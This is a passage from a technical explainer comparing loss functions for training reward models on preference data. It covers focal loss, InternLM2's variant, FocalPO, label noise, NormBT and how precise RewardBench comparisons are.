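*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves the general results behind this example. For any γ, a network that reaches the optimum gives the highest predicted probability to the option with the highest true probability, so focal loss leads to the right ranking. But for any γ above zero the loss, unlike cross-entropy, is not strictly proper. With two options, as in a preference pair, the optimum is underconfident unless the options are equally likely or one of them is certain.

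They also show how to undo the distortion. For two options, let g(p) be the ratio of the focal to the standard gradient:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p.

The true odds that annotators prefer A are then

[p / g(p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / g(1 − p)].

At p = 0.60 this gives odds of about 3 to 1, which is the original 75%. The correction needs no extra data and never changes which answer ranks higher, but it recovers the true rate only if training has reached the optimum.

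### When focal loss improves calibration

Mukhoti and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result for image classifiers. For one network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the expected calibration error was 17.5% after training with cross-entropy and 5.1% with a focal loss at γ = 3. Classification accuracy barely changed.

Both findings can be true, because Charoenphakdee and colleagues describe the optimum when the probabilities are known, while Mukhoti and colleagues measured networks trained on images that each had one label, treated as certain. With such labels, both losses are lowest when the network is completely confident in the label, and a large network that memorises its training data under cross-entropy becomes overconfident on new images.

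Focal loss pushes in the same direction as cross-entropy, but its gradient shrinks much faster as the reward gap d grows. With γ = 2, the gradient of an easy pair is close to 3e^(−3d), so for a pair with one label, each further point of gap takes about 20 times as many steps as the one before, compared with 2.7 times for cross-entropy. Training usually ends long before the network reaches the extreme confidence that would minimise the loss on that label. The pull toward underconfidence then offsets some of the overconfidence from memorising.

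How well the two effects cancel depends on the network and the data. In Charoenphakdee and colleagues' tests on a ten-class image dataset, plain cross-entropy gave the best calibration for the smallest network, and γ = 2 gave the best for the largest. With a tenth of the data, the best value for the largest network rose to 3. Across 30 other datasets, cross-entropy was better calibrated than focal loss in most cases. When the researchers added label smoothing, which already limits confidence, calibration got worse as γ rose. Combining soft targets with a focal factor is likely to cause the same problem.

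One of Mukhoti and colleagues' results supports this account. On their task most like preference modelling, a two-class task of telling positive from negative sentences, focal loss with γ = 3 raised the calibration error from 7.4% to 16.1%. They then chose the temperature that minimised each trained network's calibration error. The cross-entropy network needed a temperature of 1.8, which makes predictions less confident, and the focal network needed 0.5, which makes them more confident. After this correction, the focal network was slightly better calibrated, with an error of 1.8% against 2.6%.

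A reward model trained for one epoch on noisy labels is unlikely to have memorised them, so a focal factor is more likely to make it underconfident than to correct overconfidence. The case for using focal loss to improve calibration is stronger when the dataset is small and training runs for several epochs.

### InternLM2: a factor for correctly ranked pairs only

The best-documented focal loss in a large reward model comes from Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), whose *InternLM2 Technical Report* describes a family of open language models. They trained the reward models for one epoch on up to 2.4 million preference pairs, covering dialogue, poetry, coding, mathematics and other tasks. They used the focal loss to prevent overfitting on the many easy pairs, though they don't report how many pairs were easy or hard.

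Their ranking loss is

−(1 − 2 × max(0, p − ½))^γ × log p, with γ = 2.

For a misranked pair, p is below ½, so the maximum is zero, the factor is 1, and the pair keeps its standard loss and gradient. For a correctly ranked pair, the factor is [2(1 − p)]², which falls from 1 at a tie to 0.29 at a gap of 1 and 0.009 at a gap of 3.

This looks like a gentler focal loss, but the gradient has an odd feature. Once the gap becomes positive, the factor starts to fall, and widening the gap lowers the loss in two ways at once. For correctly ranked pairs the gradient is four times the ordinary focal gradient, so it jumps at the tie:

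| Reward gap d | Standard loss | InternLM2 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.552 |
| just above 0 | 0.500 | 1.193 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

Pairs that the model has only just ranked correctly get the largest gradient, larger than that of any misranked pair. Correctly ranked pairs get more gradient than under the standard loss up to a gap of about 0.8, so the loss acts rather like a small margin in that range and like a focal loss beyond it. If the code holds the factor fixed during differentiation, the jump in gradient at a tie disappears, and the gradient falls smoothly from 0.5 there to 0.08 at a gap of 1. Cai and colleagues give only the formula, which fits both versions.

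They add a separate penalty on each score x:

−[log(x + 5) + log(5 − x)].

This term goes to infinity as a score approaches −5 or 5, so every score has to stay between these limits. A coefficient of 0.02 makes it very weak over most of the range. The weighted slope is 0.002 at a score of 1, 0.018 at 4 and 0.2 at 4.9.

The penalty is meant to make different reward models produce scores on a similar scale, so that the developers don't have to retune the reinforcement learning for each one. It also makes the loss change when a constant is added to all scores, because the penalty is lowest at zero, but scores still aren't comparable across prompts. A pair with one certain label now has a finite best gap between its two scores. If the penalty applies in full to both scores and nothing else constrains them, that gap is about 5.2 with the standard loss and 2.8 with InternLM2's ranking loss. The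 second gap is smaller because the focal factor makes the gradient on easy pairs so weak that even a small penalty can cancel it.

### AdaJudge: a focal factor with a strength weight

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, combine a focal factor with the strength weights of the previous section. Apart from a term for the network's new components, their loss for a pair is

−w (1 − p)^γ log p.

The weight w is based on the square root of the preference strength. Strengths of 1, 2 and 3 would give weights of 1, 1.41 and 1.73, a much flatter scale than NVIDIA's original one. While w reflects how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer, (1 − p)^γ reflects how far the model is from agreeing with them. A pair with a strong preference therefore adds little to the loss if the model already ranks it correctly with high confidence.

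Miao and colleagues use small focal exponents, from 0.5 to 0.9 depending on the base model, and also divide the reward gap by a temperature of 1.2 or 1.3, which partly offsets the effect of the exponent. With γ = 0.9 and no temperature, a pair with a reward gap of −3 has about 180 times the gradient of a pair with a gap of 3. With the temperature of 1.3 that they use for this exponent, the ratio falls to about 52, compared with 20 for the standard loss and 3,600 for a focal loss with γ = 2.

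The AdaJudge experiments do not measure what the focal factor contributes. AdaJudge also changes the network, adding layers that refine its hidden states and a component that combines three ways of turning them into a score. Miao and colleagues trained their main baselines with the same objective on the same 40,500 or so preference pairs, which is the right way to test the new network. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests resistance to differences in style, was 67.6% with the ordinary last-token score and 70.8% with AdaJudge. The ablations remove the refinement layers or use a fixed method of forming the score. None removes the focal factor or the strength weight, so the three-point gain is not evidence that either helps.

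### FocalPO: reversing the factor

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reverse the idea. They work with DPO, in which d is the gap implied by the policy's own probabilities, and want to put less weight on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. Their first version replaces (1 − p)^γ with (1 − p)^(−γ), which increases the loss on easy pairs. Training with it often produced undefined gradients, so they substituted a simpler factor that shrinks the loss on hard pairs:

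−p^γ log p.

The slope with respect to p is −p^(γ−1)(1 + γ log p). Multiplying by p(1 − p) and reversing the sign gives the gradient toward a wider gap:

p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p).

The last bracket is positive when p is close to 1, but it reaches zero at p = e^(−1/γ) and is negative below that. A negative value means that training makes a misranked pair worse. With γ = 1, this happens whenever the gap is below about −0.54:

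| Reward gap d | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | FocalPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.261 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.077 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.640 | −0.062 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.693 | −0.093 |

Liu, Yu and colleagues derive the same gradient but do not discuss the change of sign. Their experiments avoid it because they fix γ at 0.05, where the sign changes at p = e^(−20), about two in a billion, or a gap of −20. But they also suggest that a thorough search over γ could improve the results, and anyone who runs one needs to know that at γ = 0.2 the sign already changes at a gap of −5. Holding the factor p^γ fixed during differentiation would prevent the sign change, since p^γ(1 − p) is never negative.

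The sign change also means that the loss on a misranked pair peaks and then falls toward zero as the gap gets more negative. A model could in principle reach a low loss by ignoring the annotators who disagree with it, however many there are. With γ = 0.05 and 75% of annotators preferring A, the loss still has a sensible local minimum at a gap of 1.22, slightly wider than the standard 1.10. Ordinary training is unlikely to leave this minimum because the loss rises from there until the gap reaches about 20.

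With γ = 0.05, FocalPO only moderates DPO's emphasis on hard pairs. A pair with a reward gap of −3 gets a gradient 27% smaller than under DPO, but still about 15 times that of a pair with a gap of 3. Under FocalPO's formula, the gradient peaks at a gap of about −2.2, so moderately misranked pairs get more weight than tied ones, although Liu, Yu and colleagues describe the gradient as a bell-shaped curve that gives the highest weight to gaps close to zero.

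### Are badly misranked pairs worth the effort?

The argument for FocalPO starts from an experiment by Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They trained three language models with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, using three random seeds each, and tracked which training pairs changed order. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the gaps widened on pairs the models already ranked correctly. In the cases where they report a figure, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the misranked pairs by the time overfitting began.

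Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that much of DPO's gradient comes from pairs it cannot fix, and that a policy may learn more by strengthening its preferences on pairs it already ranks correctly. They note that a fixed margin, as in the DPO variant SimPO, also reduces the disproportionate weight on misranked pairs, which agrees with the earlier gradient calculation for a constant margin. Their policies did better than DPO's on two chat benchmarks, which gives the argument some practical support.

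The experiment supports the loss less than it appears to, because "misranked" has two meanings here. DPO normally starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference, so the implied gap of every pair is zero before training. A pair can be misranked at that point only by another measure, such as the policy giving the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. FocalPO's factor depends only on the implied gap, so it starts out the same for every pair.

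The implied reward gap and the policy's own ranking can disagree for a long time. Suppose the log probability of the rejected answer starts out 20 higher than that of the chosen answer. With β = 0.01, the value Liu, Yu and colleagues use for one of their two models, training has to widen the implied gap by only 0.2 before the chosen answer becomes more likely. With β = 0.1, it has to widen the gap by 2, at which point the standard gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. A pair can therefore stay misranked because DPO gives it too little weight while the rejected answer is still more likely, and FocalPO does not correct this.

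Even where the implied gap is strongly negative, a low rate of correction has more than one explanation. If the label is wrong, or the network cannot represent the difference, less weight makes sense. But if the policy ranks a fluent false answer above a plain correct one, this is the kind of pair it can learn from. DPO's failure to correct it could equally be a reason for more weight, better data or longer training. Chen and colleagues' result shows that corrections are rare, but not which explanation is right.

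The case for down-weighting hard pairs is weaker still for a separate reward model, which has no reference policy to overcome and computes its score with a new scalar head. Accuracy on a set of pairs can rise only if some misranked pairs change order. Training on easy pairs can help indirectly, by teaching the network patterns that also apply to harder ones. Whether this helps more than training on the hard pairs directly depends on how many of the hard pairs have labels worth learning.

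## What makes a pair hard: near ties, wrong labels and similar answers

A preference pair can be hard because the two answers are about equally good, because the label is wrong, or because the answers differ in one decisive detail that the model has not learned to detect. These cases need different treatment, but a loss computed from the reward gap d alone gives them the same gradient whenever their gaps are equal.

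### Three hard pairs

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a report from Fudan University, includes examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. One pair is a near tie. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine, and the chosen answer is "What kind of running are you interested in?" while the rejected one is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" Another pair is almost certainly mislabeled. A user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the chosen answer is "That's a tough one", while the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice about dividing up the material, reviewing it regularly and staying rested.

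Xie and colleagues give an example from RewardBench in which a single detail decides which answer is better. The task is to write a function that returns the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. The two programs are identical except that, for each possible factor j, the chosen one checks whether j is prime and the rejected one checks whether n is prime. That second check always fails, so the rejected program returns 1 for every input. A reward model trained with the standard loss ranked the two programs wrongly.

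Suppose a model gives all three pairs a gap of −1. Suppose also that the annotators rated the running pair "slightly better" and the other two "much better", with the annotator of the study pair having mixed up the two answers. The gradient magnitudes are then:

| Pair | Cross-entropy | Additive margin of 3 | Strength weight of 1 or 3 | Focal factor, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running routine (near tie) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
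| Studying for a test (wrong label) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 | 0.77 |
| Largest prime factor (decisive detail) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 | 0.77 |

All four losses widen the gap in favour of the chosen answer. This is right for the prime factor pair. For the study pair, the developer wants the opposite, and the strength weight triples the push in the wrong direction. For the running pair, the push is harmless until the gap reaches zero, but all four losses keep pushing past that point. A soft target of 0.5 would stop the push at zero.

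The gaps do not stay equal during training. After the Fudan researchers trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, the average gap was 0.003 for the running pair and −5.86 for the study pair. If the prime factor pair were still near zero then, the standard loss would give the wrongly labelled study pair twice its gradient. The ratio is 3.4 with a focal factor and only 1.05 with a margin of 3. A focal loss therefore shifts weight toward confident disagreements with the label, many of which are wrong labels, and away from pairs the model has not yet learned to separate.

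### What annotator agreement can and cannot measure

Researchers usually judge label noise by how often two people choose the same answer. The Fudan report cites agreement rates of 72.6% among InstructGPT's annotators and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled its data.

We can convert agreement into an error rate if we assume that every pair has a right answer and that two annotators err independently at the same rate e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement of 72.6% then implies that 16% of labels are wrong, and 63% implies 25%.

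The same agreement rates could also come from annotators who never make mistakes but choose at random when two answers are exactly tied. They would agree 63% of the time if 74% of the pairs were ties, and 72.6% of the time if 55% were. We therefore can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether the annotators were careless or the answers were close.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA's researchers removed disagreement among annotators in stages. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale with no option for a tie, which was meant to make them look harder for small differences. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the researchers discarded outlying ratings and the 10% of pairs on which the remaining ratings still differed widely. Then dropping the near ties, 22% of the pairs, raised it only to 0.878.

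The last step made little difference because kappa weights a disagreement by the square of its size. A dispute between "slightly better" for one answer and "slightly better" for the other counts a ninth as much as a dispute between the two ends of the scale. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 therefore hardly lower kappa, although the annotators disagree about which answer is better. Near ties were the more common problem in this dataset, but kappa mostly reflects large disagreements.

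Some errors have nothing to do with either answer's content. NVIDIA's annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, and the difference was relatively large among slight preferences. The answer they read last may have made the stronger impression. Better language models may also have happened to write more of the second answers, which would fit the separate helpfulness ratings, since those favor the second answer by about as much.

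### Automatic estimates of label noise

Software can estimate label noise without a second round of annotation. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran five datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels which conflict with a trained classifier's predictions:

| Dataset | Annotators | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
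| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

The two high figures probably greatly overstate the share of wrong preferences. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from single answers, and their count for HH-RLHF is roughly twice the number of pairs, so each answer seems to have been entered separately. A good answer that lost to a better one is then labeled bad, and a classifier given only that answer will contradict the label even though the annotator made no mistake. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict about half of these single-answer labels.

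The low figures don't prove that the labels are right, either, because the method finds only inconsistent labels. If the language model that labelled UltraFeedback consistently favoured longer answers, a classifier would learn the same bias and not flag the resulting errors.

Pan and colleagues point out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. Corrections that assume the same error rate everywhere, such as uniform label smoothing, therefore fit preference data badly. The Fudan researchers tried traditional methods for noisy labels and found them poorly suited to preferences for the same reason.

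### Ten reward models judge the labels

Their own method estimates noise separately for each pair. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different random order. For every pair, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten reward gaps, and they call the mean the preference strength.

About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, meaning the models ranked the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on those labels.

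To check whether such labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, sorted it by preference strength and compared the two sets of labels in groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of those with the lowest.

GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on 54% of the pairs with a gap near zero, which suggests that these pairs are mostly near ties. If many of them contained a clear difference that the reward models had missed, agreement should have been well over half. This may be particular to HH-RLHF, which consists of ordinary conversation. In a dataset of programs and proofs, a gap near zero could more often mean that the reward models missed an error.

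Most labels at the low end seem to be wrong, but not all. If GPT-4 is always right, reversing the 500 labels there would correct 418 and spoil 82. But GPT-4 and the reward models could both be biased toward long, confident answers, and they would then agree with each other even when an annotator had rejected such an answer because of a mistake. The ten reward models also share their architecture and data, so a systematic error in one is likely to appear in all of them, and training more models in the same way would not reveal it.

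### Reversing, softening and adding a margin

The researchers next split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The results suggested three groups:

| Position in the ranking | Accuracy when trained on this group alone | Treatment that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | worse than guessing | reversing the labels, or softening them |
| 20% to 40% | about 50% | a margin, slightly; soft labels did almost nothing |
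| Highest 60% | well above guessing | a margin, plus soft labels for the strongest tenth |

The result for the lowest group does not by itself show that the labels are wrong. The researchers selected these pairs because they contradict what the ten models learned from the rest of the data. A model trained only on them will learn the opposite patterns and do badly on ordinary validation pairs, whether the labels are mistakes or a minority's sincere preferences. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence of error.

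Reversing a label changes the size of the update as well as its direction. The study pair has a gap of −5.86 and a gradient magnitude of 0.997 under the standard loss. With the label reversed, the gap is 5.86 and the magnitude is 0.003, because the model already ranks the pair in the new order. The correction mainly removes the large update that the wrong label produced.

The margin in these experiments is the preference strength. (The printed formula subtracts it after the logarithm, which is presumably a misprint, because there it would be a constant with no effect on the gradient.) Unlike a margin based on annotators' ratings, it can be negative. If the study pair keeps its original label and gets a margin of −5.86, its gradient magnitude at a gap of −1 falls from 0.73 to 0.008, whereas a rating of "much better" would have raised it.

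This protection fades as the new model becomes more like the old ones. When the gap on a pair equals its margin, d − m is zero and the gradient magnitude is 0.5. If the new model reproduced the average gaps exactly, every pair would have this same gradient magnitude, including those with wrong labels. This may be why a margin alone was not enough against noise.

The researchers compared the treatments on three versions of the validation set: the original labels, GPT-4's labels, and only the pairs on which the two agree. On the original labels, the standard loss and the margin alone did best, but their accuracy peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then declined. Their accuracy fluctuated on the other two versions. Models trained with reversed or softened labels stayed steady on all three. The researchers conclude that the standard loss had learned the annotators' errors, which recur in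 the validation set. The stable results on the agreed pairs support this conclusion, since those labels are undisputed. For the disputed pairs, the ranking of the methods depends on whether one trusts GPT-4 or the annotators.

### Why near-identical answers get weak updates

The prime factor pair is hard because the network represents its two answers similarly. The gradient with respect to d doesn't capture this difficulty, because how far a pair moves the network's weights in training also depends on how differently the network represents the two answers.

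For the scalar head, the derivation takes only a few steps. Write h for the hidden state at the last token and w for the head's weights. The score is w · h + b, where w · h is the weighted sum that the head computes and b is a constant. In the reward gap the constant cancels:

d = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected).

If one entry of w rises by a small amount, d changes by that amount times the difference between the two hidden states at that entry. The slopes of d with respect to w are therefore simply the list h_chosen − h_rejected. Multiplying by the slope of the loss, −(1 − p), gives the gradient for the head:

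−(1 − p) × (h_chosen − h_rejected).

Its norm, the overall length of this list of slopes, is

(1 − p) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

The second factor is the distance between the two representations. It is usually small for two programs that differ in one letter, because their hidden states are similar, and tends to be large for a refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request.

The distance between a pair's answers can affect the update more than the ranking error does. A misranked pair with a gap of −1 has 1 − p = 0.73, and a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 1 has 1 − p = 0.27. The correctly ranked pair moves the head more if its answers are more than 2.7 times as far apart as the misranked pair's. If its gap were 3, they would need to be about 15 times as far apart.

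The effect on the reward gap is more lopsided still. One plain gradient step on the head, with learning rate η, changes d by

η × (1 − p) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖².

At equal p, the gap changes at a rate proportional to the square of the distance, so a pair with a tenth of the distance changes a hundred times more slowly. The formula for d also shows that two near-identical answers can't have a large gap in either direction unless the head's weights are large. Otherwise, their gap stays close to zero and the pair looks like a near tie.

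### An exact result for the head, a bound for the rest

The scalar head holds a few thousand weights out of billions. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove only an upper bound. They assume that if two answers have similar hidden states, then a small change to the network's weights also affects those hidden states in similar ways, with a constant L limiting how quickly the effects can diverge. Under that assumption, the gradient norm for the whole network is at most

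(1 − p) × k × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖, where k = √(1 + L²‖w‖²).

Such a bound implies weak updates for close pairs, provided L is not too large, but it does not imply strong updates for distant ones. The assumption can also fail if two different texts produce almost the same hidden state through different computations in the network, because a change in the weights could then quickly separate their hidden states.

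Measurements mostly support the claim. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal reward gaps, so that 1 − p was almost constant within each group, and found that the gradient norm still rose with distance. They also compared distance with the norm of the gradient of d over all weights. The correlation was 0.93 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 after some training. Distance is a good substitute for the full calculation in these two small models, though it is less accurate early in Llama's training.

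On RewardBench, the Reasoning category had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Many of its pairs, like the prime factor example, consist of a correct program and a copy with one bug.

### NormBT

The correction that Xie and colleagues propose, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that falls as the distance grows:

−[μ / (‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ + ε)] × log σ(d).

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and μ is a running average of the distance. Training treats the whole weight as a constant, so the network can't lower its loss by pushing the two representations apart to shrink the weight. Suppose the running average is 10. For the scalar head, the effect on two pairs is:

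| | Near-identical answers, ranked wrongly | Very different answers, ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap d | −1 | 1 |
| 1 − p | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Distance | 2 | 20 |
| Gradient norm, standard loss | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| NormBT weight | 5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient norm, NormBT | 7.3 | 2.7 |

With NormBT, the ratio between the two gradient norms is now the ratio between the two values of 1 − p, so distance no longer affects how far each pair moves the head's weights. A step on the head still changes the gap d in proportion to the distance, however, so the correctly ranked pair's gap widens almost four times as fast as the misranked pair's gap closes. Dividing by the squared distance would remove this effect too, but it would give near-duplicates enormous weights in the loss.

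The running average keeps the overall size of the updates steady. Hidden states can grow or shrink during training, and a weight of 1/distance would then change the size of every update. With the running average, most pairs have a weight not far from 1. After each batch, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance, so one unusual batch changes little. For example, a batch with a mean distance of 12 moves an average of 10 to 10.2.

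Without the running average, NormBT did worse than the standard loss. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Xie and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, so dividing every loss by a typical distance could make all the steps too small or too large.

Common ways of stabilising training don't solve the problem of hard pairs. Gradient clipping limits the size of a whole batch's update but doesn't change each pair's share of it. Layer normalisation puts hidden states on a common scale, but those of two similar answers remain close together.

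APLOT also gives more weight to similar answers, by assigning them larger margins. At a gap of zero, though, a margin can at most double the gradient magnitude, from 0.5 to 1. NormBT's weight has no such limit for pairs that are very close.

### Close pairs that deserve little weight

Xie and colleagues recognise that a small distance can arise either because the answers differ in a subtle but decisive way or because they are near-duplicates whose label carries almost no information. The standard loss gives both kinds of pair weak updates, which is desirable for near-duplicates. NormBT strengthens the updates for both.

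Xie and colleagues argue that subtle differences dominate in their data, because people annotated or curated most of the pairs and the researchers removed pairs with identical ratings. This argument is reasonable for code with a known bug but less convincing for conversation. The running pair shows that different ratings do not guarantee a meaningful difference, and its two short questions probably have similar representations. Xie and colleagues also warn that NormBT could amplify noise in datasets with many near-duplicates. But the study pair's answers are a four-word remark and a paragraph, so NormBT would probably reduce the weight of its wrong label.

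Pan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similarity. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled answers with the model's predictions for other answers, with a penalty that rises with the distance between the texts' embeddings and with the disagreement between label and prediction. It has to match only a set fraction of the data, so the labels that fit worst with the predictions for similar texts drop out of training. In an artificial example, matching 60% of the data excluded every wrong label.

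Such a rule is risky for the prime factor pair. The two programs have almost the same embedding but opposite labels, so if the model scores both as good, the correct label on the faulty program looks like noise. SelectiveRM might discard that label, whereas NormBT would give the pair extra weight. Running both programs would show which treatment is right, but for most pairs without such a test, someone has to read the answers.

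## Accuracy of reward models trained with different losses

Researchers who propose a loss usually report that it works, and some take their comparison figures from other papers. Isolating the effect of a loss requires training the same network on the same pairs several times, changing only the loss. Three groups have done this and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

Liu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-27B with eight losses on the 80,000 pairs of their Skywork dataset. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA's researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with three losses on 6,766 pairs. They ran the comparison twice, starting once from the language model itself and once from a regression model, a network they had already trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings. Xie and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, using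 five losses and 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a pool of public datasets. The overall scores were:

| Loss | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B | Llama 70B, from regression model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise cross-entropy | 93.8 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| Cross-entropy with temperature | 93.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Focal | 93.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Focal, InternLM2's factor | 93.4 | – | – | – | – |
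| Hinge | 93.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Additive margin from ratings | – | 91.5 | 93.0 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Strength weight | – | 92.7 | 93.7 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Soft target of 0.9 | – | – | – | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| NormBT | – | – | – | 73.6 | 77.0 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, except that the two 70B columns share a base model and preference data.

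Only pointwise cross-entropy clearly failed, scoring six points below the pairwise loss, mostly because of Chat, where it scored 74.9% against 95.8%. But it had the best Safety score of all eight losses, 94.0%. The training data may explain this difference. Almost three quarters of the Skywork pairs come from datasets in which an existing reward model scored five generated answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became the pair. Even the worst of the five may be a good answer. The safety pairs contrast refusals with compliant answers, so it makes more sense to label a single answer "good" or "bad".

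The tempered log replaces −log p with

(1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t), where t is negative.

The loss has a gradient magnitude of p^(1−t) × (1 − p). With t = −1, a pair with a reward gap of −3 has a gradient of 0.002, compared with 0.953 under cross-entropy, while a pair with a gap of 3 keeps almost all of its gradient. The loss nearly ignores badly misranked pairs, a much stronger version of what FocalPO proposes for DPO. The reward model trained with it scored 0.6 points higher in Chat than the one trained with cross-entropy, but 4.0 points lower in Chat-Hard.

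### How precise is a RewardBench score?

RewardBench's overall score weights its four categories equally, though they differ in size. The percentages that Xie and colleagues report are consistent with 358 tasks in Chat, 456 in Chat-Hard and 740 in Safety, which leaves 1,431 of the 2,985 tasks for Reasoning. One Chat task therefore changes the overall score by 0.07 points, about four times as much as an average Reasoning task.

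If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a category score is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n the number of tasks. For the 27-billion-parameter model trained with cross-entropy, this gives about 1.1 points in Chat, 1.3 in Chat-Hard, 1.0 in Safety and 0.5 in Reasoning. The standard error of the mean of the four scores is a quarter of the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 0.5 points. For the 2-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy is much lower, it is about 0.8 points.

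Because all the models are tested on the same tasks, the difference between two scores is more precise than this. If exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of the tasks in each category, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points. By this measure, the first five losses in the 27B column are tied. The tempered log's deficit of 0.9 points is borderline, and margin mean squared error's deficit of 1.5 points is probably more than sampling error.

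Liu and colleagues conclude that the standard cross-entropy (Bradley-Terry) loss remains the best overall. However, its lead over the focal loss comes from five or six Chat tasks. Averaged over the other three categories, cross-entropy scores 93.2, the focal loss 93.4 and cross-entropy with a temperature 93.6. The results support the weaker conclusion that no alternative clearly beat cross-entropy.

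Sampling error accounts only for the choice of test tasks. Training also adds noise, because the order of the pairs and the initial weights of the scalar head are random. The model trained with a temperature scored 1.5 points lower in Chat and 0.7 points higher in Safety. A temperature should hardly affect how a model ranks answers, so these differences give a rough idea of how much noise training adds.

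Repeated training with different random seeds measures this noise directly. Among the three groups, only Xie and colleagues report such runs, and only for NormBT against the standard loss. They trained five models with each loss on 40,000 pairs. NormBT was ahead by an average of 1.46 points, with an uncertainty of ±0.61. If that is a standard error, as it is in the accompanying figure, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.61 × √5, or about 1.4 points. In the two columns for small models, the soft target is the only loss besides NormBT that differs from cross-entropy by more than that. It scored 2.3 points lower on the 2-billion-parameter model.

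The 3B column also contains an error. The four category scores for cross-entropy average 74.7, but Xie and colleagues print an overall score of 75.2. If the category scores are right, strength weights did slightly better than cross-entropy, and NormBT's gain over cross-entropy is 2.3 points, not 1.7.

Ordinary training choices can affect accuracy as much as some changes to the loss. On the 2-billion-parameter model, weighting pairs by preference strength raised accuracy by 0.3 points over cross-entropy, while clipping the gradient at 5.0 raised it by 0.4 points without changing the loss.

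### Tuning, checkpoints and overlapping prompts

A loss with an extra setting can perform badly because that setting was poorly chosen. Liu and colleagues do not report their values for the focal exponent, the margins, the temperature or t, or say whether they tuned the learning rate for each loss. Since these values largely determine how each loss behaves, the results apply to one unknown configuration of each. The formula they give for "focal with penalty" also omits the penalty that kept InternLM2's scores between −5 and 5.

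The other two groups tuned more carefully. Xie and colleagues searched a range of learning rates for the standard loss, then searched around the best of these for margins, strength weights and soft targets. The NVIDIA researchers tried three learning rates for each loss.

However, the NVIDIA researchers used RewardBench to choose their models as well as to test them. One pass through 6,766 pairs takes about 53 steps with their batch size of 128, and they saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They tested the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss on RewardBench, then reported the best score. If four equally good checkpoints have independent scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best will on average exceed their mean by 0.3. They did this for all three losses, so it does not explain why strength weights scored highest. But it makes all the scores slightly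 too high, which matters when comparing them with other groups' scores.

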